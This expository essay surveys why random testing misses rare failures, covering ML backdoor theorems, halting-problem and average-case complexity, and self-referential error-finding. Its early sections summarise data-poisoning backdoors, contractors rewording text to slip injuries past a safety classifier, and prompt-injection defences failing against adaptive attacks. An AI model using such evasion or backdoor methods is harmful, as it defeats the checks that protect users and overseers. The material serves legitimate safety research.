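These theorems concern a dishonest trainer, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training produces such hidden rules. They also depend on how the rule gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on some of the training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then training on similar examples is a way to learn it. A defender with full access to the model and as many correctly labelled examples can therefore repeat the process and reconstruct the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. The argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues'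 constructions, because they put the secret into the model directly or into the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's defender also needs labelled examples of triggering inputs, which a tester facing an unknown rare subset doesn't have.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some kinds of task a user can remove a hidden rule without finding it, and adding random noise to inputs can neutralise rules that depend on small changes.

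### Training on the failures that people find

If people can recognise a failure, developers can look for failures and add them to the training data, a method called *adversarial training*. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), on a task that stood in for avoiding catastrophes. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote continuations that described an injury but got past the classifier, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested changes of wording. The researchers trained new classifiers on these continuations.

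Adversarial training made failures harder to find. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final classifier. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes.

A large random test showed none of this improvement. Among 100,033 randomly drawn snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the two intermediate versions missed three and two. With so few misses, the test could not distinguish a classifier from one that took twice as much effort to defeat. To get such a low miss rate, the researchers set the threshold so strictly that the classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets.

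Twenty-six minutes of one contractor's time is still little protection if a single failure would be catastrophic. Redwood Research, which ran the project, later added a note to its announcement calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

### Fixed tests and adaptive search

More recent studies have found much larger gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences meant to stop language models from following malicious prompts. Their reported failure rates were mostly near zero, but most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them.

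Such a gap can appear even when nobody is malicious. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meetings, using only questions that a participant might naturally ask. Random questions exposed a failure 2.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for questions chosen by taking earlier failures into account. Neither number estimates how often users would encounter a failure, because users did not choose the questions.

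Random testing can show that large errors are rare without showing how large they can get. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (October 2026) simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware, where every manufactured device differs slightly from the design. For each of 120 networks, they compared 1,000 random devices with one found by search, all within the permitted tolerances. The device found by search always had a larger error than all the random ones, typically 1.6 times the worst of them. Random testing correctly showed that devices this bad are rare, with at most a 0.37% chance of drawing one for any given network. But for 11 of the 39 networks that simulated a heat exchanger, a device found by search had an error above 1% in the average pressure, and none of the random devices did.

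Testing more random devices helped little. For four of the networks, Roy and colleagues drew 100,000 devices, and the worst had only 47% to 68% of the error found by search. The gap depended partly on small random manufacturing flaws, which the search had held fixed. For 4 of the 120 networks, the device settings found by search were no longer worse than the worst of 200 random devices when the researchers redrew these flaws. The error found by search is also only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better search might find a worse device.

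## Can a problem be easy on almost all inputs and unsolvable on the rest?

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that every algorithm fails on some inputs, so finding and fixing failures will never remove them all. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running might stop later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gets every case right. His theorem leaves open how common the failures are, and they could be too rare to show up in an average.

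### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a tester H takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt". A programmer can then build H into another program, D. D takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops at once.

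When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". H is wrong in both cases, so no such tester can exist. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument* because it relies on the cases where a program receives its own text, which lie on the diagonal of a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts across the top.

The input D that defeats H is self-referential, since it contains H and its behaviour depends on H's output about D. The argument also applies to testers that may output "I don't know", run for ever or give wrong answers. Valmari (2013) considers such testers in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* and calls the cases a tester fails on *hard* for that tester. Every tester has a hard case, which its developer can fix by adding the right answer to a list. But the repaired tester has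 another hard case, and so does the tester produced by each later repair. Every tester therefore has infinitely many hard cases, although no single case is hard for all testers.

### Almost every random program falls off its tape

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved that a very simple algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all programs. *Asymptotic probability one* means that the share of programs of size n on which the algorithm succeeds approaches 100% as n grows.

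Their programs run on a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and the machine is in one of n states. For each state and each symbol under the head, the program specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which may be a special halt state. The head starts at the left end of the tape, which extends forever to the right, and every cell starts at 0. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting.

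A program with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction writes one of two symbols, moves in one of two directions and goes to one of n + 1 next states, so it can take 4(n + 1) forms. This gives (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible programs, all equally likely under the test distribution.

As a warm-up, Hamkins and Miasnikov count the programs in which no instruction leads to the halt state. These programs cannot halt, and anyone can recognise them by reading through the instructions. A random instruction avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of such programs is

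(n/(n + 1))^(2n)

This is 14.9% for 10 states and 13.7% for 100, and it tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%.

The algorithm in the main theorem runs the program until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in. One of these must happen within n steps, because there are only n states. The algorithm gives an answer if the program halts or falls off, but not if a state repeats.

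The next state is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so a program with a huge number of states is unlikely to repeat one early in its run. As long as every state is new, each instruction the machine follows is a fresh random choice, and the head is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore wanders at random from the end of the tape, and half of all programs send it off in the first step. By a theorem of George Pólya, such a random walk eventually falls off the end with probability one, though about 8% of walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and 0.8% after 10,000.

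The last step of the proof is to choose a number of steps k so large that nearly all walks have fallen off by then, and a number of states n so large that hardly any program repeats a state or halts within k steps. With a million states and k = 100, the chance of an early repeat or halt is about 0.5%, so at least 91% of these programs therefore fall off the tape within 100 steps.

The theorem is correct but gives little information about programs that do any meaningful computation. Almost all random programs fall off the tape, so the programs that halt have asymptotic probability zero. A tester that always output "does not halt" without reading the program would also have an accuracy close to 100%. Unlike this tester, the algorithm is never wrong, because it gives no answer when it cannot determine whether a program halts.

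### Other problems with a trivial typical case

*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes a theory built on results of this type. *Generic-case complexity* measures how long an algorithm takes on all inputs except a set whose share tends to zero as inputs get longer. The algorithm may run forever on the excluded inputs, but it must never give a wrong answer. The idea came from group theory, where researchers in the 1990s noticed that simple strategies often worked on problems that no algorithm can solve completely.

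Such a strategy can be very simple for another unsolvable problem, the Post Correspondence Problem. The input is a list of pairs of words. The question is whether a sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, can be chosen so that the first words, joined in order, spell the same text as the second words joined in order. Any solution must begin with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other, so an algorithm can answer "no" whenever the list contains no such pair. For random lists of 20 pairs, with words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, this leaves at most about 0.04% of inputs unanswered.

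The share of inputs left unsolved shrinks exponentially for the Post Correspondence Problem as the lists grow, but a theorem in Valmari's survey rules out exponential shrinking for the halting problem on random Turing machines, whatever kind of tape they have.

A cleverer algorithm may not make the rare hard inputs easy. Gilman and colleagues cite a theorem by Nancy Lynch about solvable problems that have no fast algorithm. Each such problem has a set of inputs on which every correct algorithm is slow, with only finitely many exceptions per algorithm. But Lynch's construction runs through all possible algorithms, so nobody can use it in practice to produce hard inputs.

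### Does the result depend on the machine?

Hamkins and Miasnikov's proof depends on the tape having an end that the machine's head can fall off, but many textbooks use a tape that is infinite in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence unsatisfactory and leave the two-way tape as an open question. It was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen returned to it in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015). The warm-up count, which settles about 13.5% of programs, does carry over to every kind of tape.

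The choice of programming language can change the answer just as much. Valmari invents a variant of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. By adding spaces, programmers can still write everything they could before. But almost every text of a given length halts at once, so a tester that only counts spaces succeeds almost always. Valmari describes such cases as "an anomaly stealing the result" because the theorem is true for a reason largely unrelated to what made the problem interesting.

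Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, show that the choice of encoding can make the answer yes or no. They number the programs of a general-purpose language 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one new numbering, the original programs have only square numbers, and every other number stands for a program that halts at once. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, so the other 99.9% of cases are trivial.

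In another numbering, every odd number stands for program 1, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 stands for program 2, every number divisible by 4 but not by 8 stands for program 3, and so on. Program m then accounts for 1/2^m of all numbers. If an algorithm could recognise and solve a set of cases whose share is 100% in the limit, that set would include at least one copy of every program. We could then decide whether any program halts by searching for a copy that the algorithm handles. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no such algorithm exists for this numbering.

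Valmari uses copies in a similar way to make the diagonal program common. In some languages, every program has so many equivalent versions that they make up at least a fixed share of all long programs. The tester also fails on equivalent versions of the diagonal program, because they halt on exactly the same inputs. So in these languages, when programs are given their own text as input, at least a fixed share of the cases are hard, however long the programs get.

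Self-reference makes a clear difference in languages whose compilers ignore anything written after the end of a program. Most long texts in such a language are short programs followed by junk. The junk doesn't affect whether a program halts with no input, so a list of the right answers for all programs up to some length can cover any share of cases below 100%. (Such a list exists, though it may be impossible to work out what is on it.) But when a program receives its own text as input, the junk is part of that input and can affect whether the program halts. Valmari proves that every tester then fails on more than some fixed positive share of cases, at infinitely many lengths.

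For ordinary C++ without comments, Valmari proves a similar result about pairs of a program and an input file. The proof uses one program P that reads the length of its input as a code for a tester. P runs that tester on P itself paired with every input of the same length, and does the opposite of what the tester outputs. P also looks at the last bit of its input, so that the hard cases include both halting and non-halting ones. The tester therefore fails on every pair of P and an input of that length, and these pairs make up a fixed share of all pairs of that total size.

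But this share can be very small. Each extra byte in P divides it by 256, so if P is 1,000 bytes long, the proof guarantees a share of only about 10^−2411. The share stays above zero in the limit, but if it were that small, no random test would find a hard case in practice. The theorem leaves open whether the actual share is much larger.

Bienvenu and colleagues avoid most encoding tricks by considering only *optimal* languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that for every algorithm, the share of failures stays above some positive number as programs get longer. The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. In an optimal language, any description of this number is at least about n bits long. Suppose an algorithm failed on only one program in 2^d. Someone could run it on all programs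 of up to n bits, wait until only that share had no answer, and count the "halts" answers. Correcting this count to the true number would take only about n − d bits. For large d, this description would be too short, so the share of failures cannot become arbitrarily small.

Whether the hard cases of the halting problem are rare depends on the machine, the encoding and whether programs receive their own text, so these results give no general answer. A uniform distribution over program texts is also a poor model of the programs people write, since nobody chooses instructions at random.

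### P, NP and the state of the question in 2026

When an algorithm can solve a problem by trying all the possibilities, the question is how quickly the problem can be solved. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, an algorithm can easily check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every group of 300. Thousands of problems in NP are *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

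Nobody has settled whether P equals NP. On 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who uses the Facebook example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. In November, Anthropic proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, which concerns computations that use only addition and multiplication, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). They quote Scott Aaronson as feeling that a proof is "not far", but Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime.

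A proof that P ≠ NP would concern only the worst case. As Fortnow points out, solvers could still work well on all the problems people care about. Theorists need a definition of "easy on average" to say when that happens.

### Levin's definition of easy on average

Leonid Levin developed such a theory in the 1980s. A *distributional problem* is a computational problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs. Under the obvious definition of "easy", polynomial average running time, whether a problem is easy can depend on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every input of length n except one in 2^n, and 2^n steps on that one. The average is less than n + 1. On a slower machine that needs t² steps for every t steps of the original, the rare input takes 4^n steps and by itself adds 2^n to the average, so a problem that was easy on the first machine is hard on the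 second.

Levin's definition removes the flaw by taking a small power of the running time before averaging. In a version that Gilman and colleagues give, an algorithm with running time T(x) is polynomial on average if there are constants ε > 0 and c such that, for every n,

average of T(x)^ε over inputs of length up to n ≤ c·n

On the slower machine in the example, setting ε = 1/2 reduces 4^n to 2^n, so the rare input again adds only 1 to the average. The definition also limits how common slow inputs can be, since the algorithm can take more than t steps on at most a fraction c·n/t^ε of inputs.

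Unlike Levin's definition, generic-case complexity does not require slower inputs to be rarer. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^n steps on 1/n of the inputs of length n, and n steps on the rest. It is fast in the generic sense because 1/n tends to zero as n grows, but not by Levin's definition, because inputs that take exponential time would have to be much rarer.

The choice of distribution needs a limit too. If any distribution were allowed, someone could put all the weight on the hardest inputs, and the average case would be as bad as the worst. Theorists therefore usually consider *samplable distributions*, which an efficient program can draw inputs from. These cover inputs made by other software and by an adversary with limited computing time. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, then some NP problem is hard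 on average when inputs are drawn uniformly at random.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

An algorithm that is fast on average can be stopped when it takes too long and made to output "I don't know". Levin's definition is equivalent to having an algorithm that, for any chosen δ, is never wrong, outputs "I don't know" on at most a share δ of inputs, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Theorists call such algorithms *errorless*. A weaker requirement allows unmarked wrong answers on a share δ of inputs.

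Turning an errorless algorithm into one that sometimes errs is trivial, because the algorithm can guess instead of outputting "I don't know". The reverse is difficult in general. For problems in NP, a user can catch a false "yes" by checking the proposed solution, but a false "no" comes with no solution to check.

The two requirements certainly differ for the halting problem. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if wrong answers are allowed, then for any target failure rate, some algorithm gets below it at infinitely many program lengths. For a natural class of optimal languages, this is impossible if the algorithm may leave questions unanswered but never answer wrongly. In those languages, only algorithms that do not reveal where they fail can reach the lowest failure rates.

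### A world with hard inputs that nobody can find

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians could then prove. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in what cryptography is possible. Only two of them have *one-way functions*, which the hidden backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on.

| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | Cryptography |
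|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no one-way functions |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | no one-way functions |
| Pessiland | hard | hard | no one-way functions |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | digital signatures, but no public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | public-key encryption as well |

In Heuristica, every efficient fast solver for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but for any samplable distribution there is a solver that almost never meets them. The hard inputs exist but, unlike sorted lists, they do not come out of any efficient source often enough to trouble a solver designed for that source. (Finding the errors of one solver that is already fixed is a separate problem, and an easier one.)

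Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) still treated the choice between the five worlds as an open question. A proof that P = NP would rule out Heuristica. If P ≠ NP, ruling it out would require proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

The usual way to prove such a link is a *reduction*, a procedure that solves any input, however unusual, by giving several typical-looking inputs to a solver that is right only on average. Reductions of this kind exist for some problems outside NP. For NP-complete problems, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found a barrier in 2003. They considered reductions in which all the questions to the solver are fixed before any is answered, and which work with any solver for a problem in NP that is usually right under a samplable distribution. If an NP-complete problem had such a reduction, then every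 "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof too, given a small amount of extra information for each input length. The *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on NP, would then collapse to its third level, which most theorists think does not happen.

The argument turns the reduction into a way of checking a "no" answer. A checker uses the reduction to generate many questions and passes them to a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover must support each "yes" with a solution that the checker can verify, so it can lie only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The checker knows from the extra information roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", so it can detect frequent lies by counting the "yes" answers. A few lies could go undetected, but the reduction still works when a few answers are wrong.

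The barrier doesn't show that Heuristica is the real world, because it doesn't rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or proofs that use the solver's code rather than only its answers. In 2021, Shuichi Hirahara used the second approach to prove that NP is hard on average if certain problems in NP, those whose "yes" cases have exactly one proof, take nearly exponential time in the worst case. That assumption is much stronger than P ≠ NP.

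Assumptions about exponential time also warrant more caution now than in 2021. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions a new algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a related and widely used conjecture about how long it takes to satisfy a set of logical constraints. Hirahara's assumption is different, and his theorem remains true whether or not that assumption holds. Fortnow expects the new algorithm will never beat the solvers in everyday use, which have no comparable worst-case guarantee.

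## What happens when an algorithm is asked about its own errors or predictions?

In Heuristica, every efficient source of inputs has a fast solver that almost never fails on it. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if P and NP differ, no single fast solver for an NP-complete problem can do this for every source. They write a formula about the solver's own mistakes and run the solver on it.

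### One solver for every source

The proof concerns *SAT*, the best-known NP-complete problem. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to the variables makes it true. The formula "(x or y) and not x" is satisfiable because it is true when x is false and y is true, while "x and not x" is unsatisfiable because it is false for either value of x. The task in SAT is to decide whether a given formula is satisfiable. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10^90 possible assignments.

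Levin's theory starts from a distribution and then looks for an algorithm. Gutfreund and colleagues point out that this order suits cryptographers, who want to generate hard problems. Someone who relies on a solver often doesn't know the distribution of future inputs. They therefore use a more demanding definition, due to Valentine Kabanets. A problem L belongs to the class *Pseudo_p P* if a single polynomial-time algorithm B exists such that, for every samplable distribution D and every sufficiently large n,

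Pr[B(x) = L(x)] ≥ p

Here x is an input of length n drawn from D, and L(x) is its correct answer. The class *Pseudo_p BPP* is defined the same way, except that B may toss coins.

If p were close to 1, such an algorithm would be nearly as useful as one that is always right, because no efficient program could keep producing inputs that the algorithm gets wrong. Gutfreund and colleagues give the name Super-Heuristica to an imaginary world where NP is hard in the worst case but its problems have algorithms like this, and their theorem rules that world out.

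### Turning a decider into a search procedure

Suppose a fast program B labels every formula "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A natural plan is to write the statement "B mislabels some formula of length n" as a formula and run B on it. If the statement is true and B outputs "unsatisfiable", B has mislabeled this formula too.

But the statement may have no short proof. For example, B might label every formula "satisfiable", so that all its mistakes are on unsatisfiable formulas. Proving such a mistake requires showing that no assignment satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general.

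Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this by building a search procedure S that uses B but outputs "yes" only after finding a satisfying assignment. S first runs B on the whole formula. If B outputs "unsatisfiable", S outputs "no". Otherwise, S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs B on both of the resulting formulas. It keeps one that B labels "satisfiable" and moves on to the next variable. With 300 variables, this takes at most 601 runs of B. Once every variable has a value, S checks the values against the formula and, if they satisfy it, outputs "yes" along with the values.

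Sometimes B labels a formula "satisfiable" but labels it "unsatisfiable" both with the next variable set to false and with it set to true. At least one of these three labels must be wrong, so S outputs "error" and the three formulas. If B labels a formula "satisfiable" when all its variables are set and the formula is false, S outputs "error" and that formula.

S is never wrong when it outputs "yes". It can fail only by not outputting "yes" on a satisfiable formula, and anyone with a satisfying assignment for that formula can prove the failure by running S on it.

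### A formula about the procedure's own failures

Now consider this statement:

There is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S does not output "yes".

A proof of the statement consists of x and an assignment that satisfies x, and checking the proof takes one run of S. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a program can turn any statement with quickly checkable proofs into an equivalent formula. We call the formula for this statement φₙ. An assignment that satisfies φₙ encodes x, an assignment that satisfies x, and a record of the steps in the check. Because B is fast, the record is fairly short, and the length of φₙ is at most a fixed power of n.

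If S misses a satisfiable formula of length n, then φₙ is satisfiable. Assuming P ≠ NP, this happens for infinitely many n, because otherwise S and a finite list of corrections would solve SAT. For any such n, we can then run S on φₙ.

If S outputs "error", it supplies one or three formulas, and B mislabels at least one of them.

If S outputs "no", B has labelled φₙ "unsatisfiable". But φₙ is satisfiable, so B is wrong about φₙ itself.

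If S outputs "yes", the assignment it has found contains a satisfiable formula x on which S does not output "yes". B may still be right about x, because the search can go wrong at a later step. Running S on x helps find B's mistake. If S outputs "no", B has wrongly labelled x "unsatisfiable". If S outputs "error", B mislabels at least one of the formulas S supplies.

So the construction always ends with at most three formulas, at least one of which B mislabels, however rare B's mistakes are. Suppose B's only mistake is on one satisfiable formula of length 1,000. Random testing would almost certainly miss it. But B is right about φ₁₀₀₀ and everything S derives from it, so S finds a satisfying assignment, and the final formulas include the one B mislabels. A tester can use B more reliably to find its mistakes on short formulas when B is more accurate on long ones.

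In that example, B labels the self-referential formula correctly but gets an ordinary formula wrong. The construction ends with a mistake about φₙ itself only when S outputs "no" for φₙ.

Correcting B's labels for the formulas found this way produces a new program with its own φₙ. If P ≠ NP and the new program is still efficient, it also makes mistakes, just as every repaired halting tester has a new hard case.

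### From three formulas to a failure rate

To turn the construction into a samplable distribution, Gutfreund and colleagues need formulas of one fixed length. The construction for n produces formulas of length n or of the length of φₙ. They therefore run it twice, once for n and once for the shorter length whose φ has length n, and keep only the formulas of length n. At most six remain, and the sampler picks one at random. At infinitely many lengths, B mislabels at least one of these formulas, so it errs with probability at least 1/6.

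The theorem for algorithms that toss no coins is therefore

P ≠ NP implies that NP is not contained in Pseudo_5/6 P

Gutfreund and colleagues add that a simpler sampler produces an even higher error rate. Suppose there are six samplers, where the first always outputs the first of the six formulas, the second always outputs the second, and so on. At least one of them outputs a formula that B mislabels at infinitely many lengths, so B's error rate on that sampler is 100% at those lengths. The proof doesn't show which sampler it is.

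For randomised algorithms, the threshold is 97/100, and the assumption is that NP differs from RP, a class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve. A randomised B can give different labels to the same formula on different runs, so the construction takes a majority vote over many runs and fixes the coin tosses in advance. The final error rate is the product of three factors: 1/6 for picking the right formula, about 1/2 because that formula may have either of the two lengths, and 49% because B may still label that formula correctly in up to 51% of runs. This comes to about 4%, enough to guarantee an error rate of 3%.

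Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised this figure. A careful count gives just under 1/24 when the sampler must output formulas of a fixed length, and just under 1/6 when the length may vary. Vereshchagin then raised the second figure to just under 1/3 by changing how the sampler chooses among the three formulas. Suppose B labels one of them by tossing a coin and always labels the other two correctly. B errs 1/6 of the time if the sampler chooses each formula equally often, but half the time if it always chooses the coin-toss formula. Vereshchagin's sampler runs B repeatedly to estimate how consistent its labels are, and uses the estimate to adjust how often it chooses each formula. When B always gives each formula the same label, the sampler has no way to detect which label is wrong, so the guarantee is only 1/3. B could be right half the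 time by guessing, so no proof could guarantee an error rate above 1/2. Vereshchagin left open whether 1/2 is possible.

All these results rest on unproved assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic proved the algebraic version of P ≠ NP on the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls that version a "warmup" for the real problem. The construction finds a mistake at any length where S misses a satisfiable formula, whether or not P ≠ NP. We need the assumption only to ensure that every efficient program has such lengths.

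### Formulas that come with proof of the mistake

A tester who receives three formulas doesn't know which, if any, B mislabelled. If S misses nothing at length n, then φₙ is unsatisfiable. S may correctly output "no", and the construction then presents φₙ as a suspected mistake even though B is right about it. The theorem guarantees real mistakes at infinitely many lengths but doesn't identify those lengths.

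Gutfreund and colleagues therefore posed the problem, suggested by the computer scientist Adam Smith, of finding a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs both a satisfiable formula the solver misses and an assignment that satisfies it. Anyone could then use the assignment to verify the mistake. In *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) constructed a dream-breaker for solvers that, like S, either find an assignment or fail.

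They start with a slightly broader statement, "the solver misses a satisfiable formula whose length is between n^(1/k) and n", where k is a suitable constant, and call the corresponding formula Φₙ. If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies Φₙ, that assignment contains a missed formula and the proof that it is satisfiable, which completes the task.

The harder case is a solver that finds no assignment for any large Φₙ. Suppose Φ₁₀₀ is satisfiable and 10,000 symbols long, and the solver misses it. Then Φ₁₀₀₀₀ is true, because Φ₁₀₀ is a satisfiable formula of that length that the solver misses. The solver misses Φ₁₀₀₀₀ as well, which makes a still longer formula true, and so on. To prove that one of the long formulas is satisfiable, and so that the solver failed on it, the procedure works down this chain to a formula short enough to solve by trying every assignment. It then works back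 up, using each formula and its assignment to build an assignment for the next. An assignment for Φ₁₀₀₀₀, for example, consists mainly of the text of Φ₁₀₀ and an assignment that satisfies Φ₁₀₀.

The procedure requires only P ≠ NP for deterministic solvers, and a similar assumption for randomized ones. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that certified hard formulas could interest people who use SAT solvers to verify software. However, their theorem is about infinitely many input lengths, and they didn't test it on actual solvers.

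### What the proof needs

Producing the formulas takes more computing time than the solver uses. If B takes n^a steps, the construction takes up to n^(d·a²), where d is a constant, so doubling the exponent a quadruples the exponent of the bound. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma (2006), in *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity*, describe this as a game between one player who chooses an algorithm and another who chooses a distribution. If P ≠ NP, the distribution player wins when choosing second, after seeing the algorithm. To show that NP is hard on average, and so rule out Heuristica, that player would have to win when choosing first.

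Gutfreund and colleagues describe a sampler that picks a program at random from a slowly growing list, runs it, and outputs the result. For any efficient solver, the list eventually includes a program that generates inputs on which that solver errs. The sampler therefore gives a single distribution on which every efficient solver errs, but it needs slightly more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate shrinks slowly as the inputs get longer.

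The proof also needs the solver's code, because φₙ describes the solver's steps. A solver that took exponential time would make φₙ exponentially long, so the construction works only for efficient solvers. This restriction allows it to avoid the barrier that Bogdanov and Trevisan found, which applies to reductions that work with any solver, including one that no computer could run. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma prove, under a plausible assumption, that a reduction that worked with every solver and fixed its questions in advance could not achieve the same result.

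Finally, it needs answers that come with checkable proofs. S includes an assignment with every "yes", so it can be wrong only when it answers "no". Without that property, nobody could write φₙ as a formula of manageable length.

### Why a question to a language model is only an analogy

A tester can ask a language model to name a question that it would answer wrongly. The request resembles φₙ, but the theorem doesn't cover the reply. The prompt doesn't encode the model's computation, so the model can reply without doing anything equivalent to searching for its own mistakes. A reply that it knows of no such question isn't a demonstrated error, unlike labelling φₙ "unsatisfiable". Also, for many questions people ask language models, such as which of two essays is better, no short proof can show which answer is right.

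Someone with a model's parameters could in principle write its computation as a formula. But a model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so the full formula would have trillions of symbols, and the model would have to take it as input. The theorem avoids this problem by letting inputs grow without limit, whereas any given language model has a maximum input length.

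If a model's answers can be checked, as they can for a program with a complete set of tests, a tester can ask the model which inputs it is likely to get wrong and then test it on them. Only an experiment can show how well this works.

### Statements whose truth depends on the forecast

The formula φₙ has a fixed truth value, whatever label B gives it, because it concerns B's labels for shorter formulas. Other self-referential questions lack this separation. Suppose a forecaster has to give a probability for the following statement:

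The forecaster will give this statement a probability below 1/2.

If the forecast is below 1/2, the statement is true, and the right probability was 1. If the forecast is 1/2 or more, the statement is false, and the right probability was 0, so no forecast is right. A common score for forecasts is the square of the difference between the forecast and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 49% makes the statement true and scores 0.51², or about 0.26. A forecast of 50% makes it false and scores 0.25, the best score possible for this statement.

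A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin toss also scores 0.25 by answering 50%. Here no information is missing, and anyone who sees the forecast can work out with certainty whether the statement is true, but the forecaster has no right answer to give.

Self-reference alone doesn't cause the problem. If "below 1/2" in the statement were replaced with "above 1/2", forecasts of 0% and 100% would both be right. A forecast can also affect the outcome and still be right. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 90% if the published forecast is 0%, and falls steadily to 30% as the forecast rises to 100%, because more drivers stay at home. A forecast of about 56% is then right, because it matches the chance of a jam. In general, a right forecast exists if the chance of the event changes without jumps as the forecast changes. For the original statement, the chance jumps from 100% to 0% when the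 forecast reaches 1/2, so no forecast is right.

### Calibrated forecasts over a long series

A forecaster who faces many such statements can at least get the overall frequency right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

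Garrabrant and colleagues use a method of Kurt Gödel's for writing self-referential statements in arithmetic to define one statement for each day n. The nth statement is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below 80% on day n. They prove that this probability approaches 80% as n grows.

If the price were regularly well below 80 cents, all these statements would be true, and traders would get rich by buying. They would get rich by selling if it were regularly well above 80 cents, because the statements would then all be false. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Traders also can't exploit the jump from true to false at exactly 80 cents, because the definition requires the amount a trader buys to vary continuously with the price.

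Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. The claim becomes less plausible as you grow more confident in it and more plausible as you doubt it, so your confidence hovers around 80%.

The proportion of true statements in the series keeps returning to about 80%, so the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning they match the frequency of true statements. But each forecast is still off by about 20 or 80 percentage points, because the statement is either true or false. If 80% of the statements are true, forecasts of 80% have an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. An observer who could compute the day's price precisely enough would have an error of zero.

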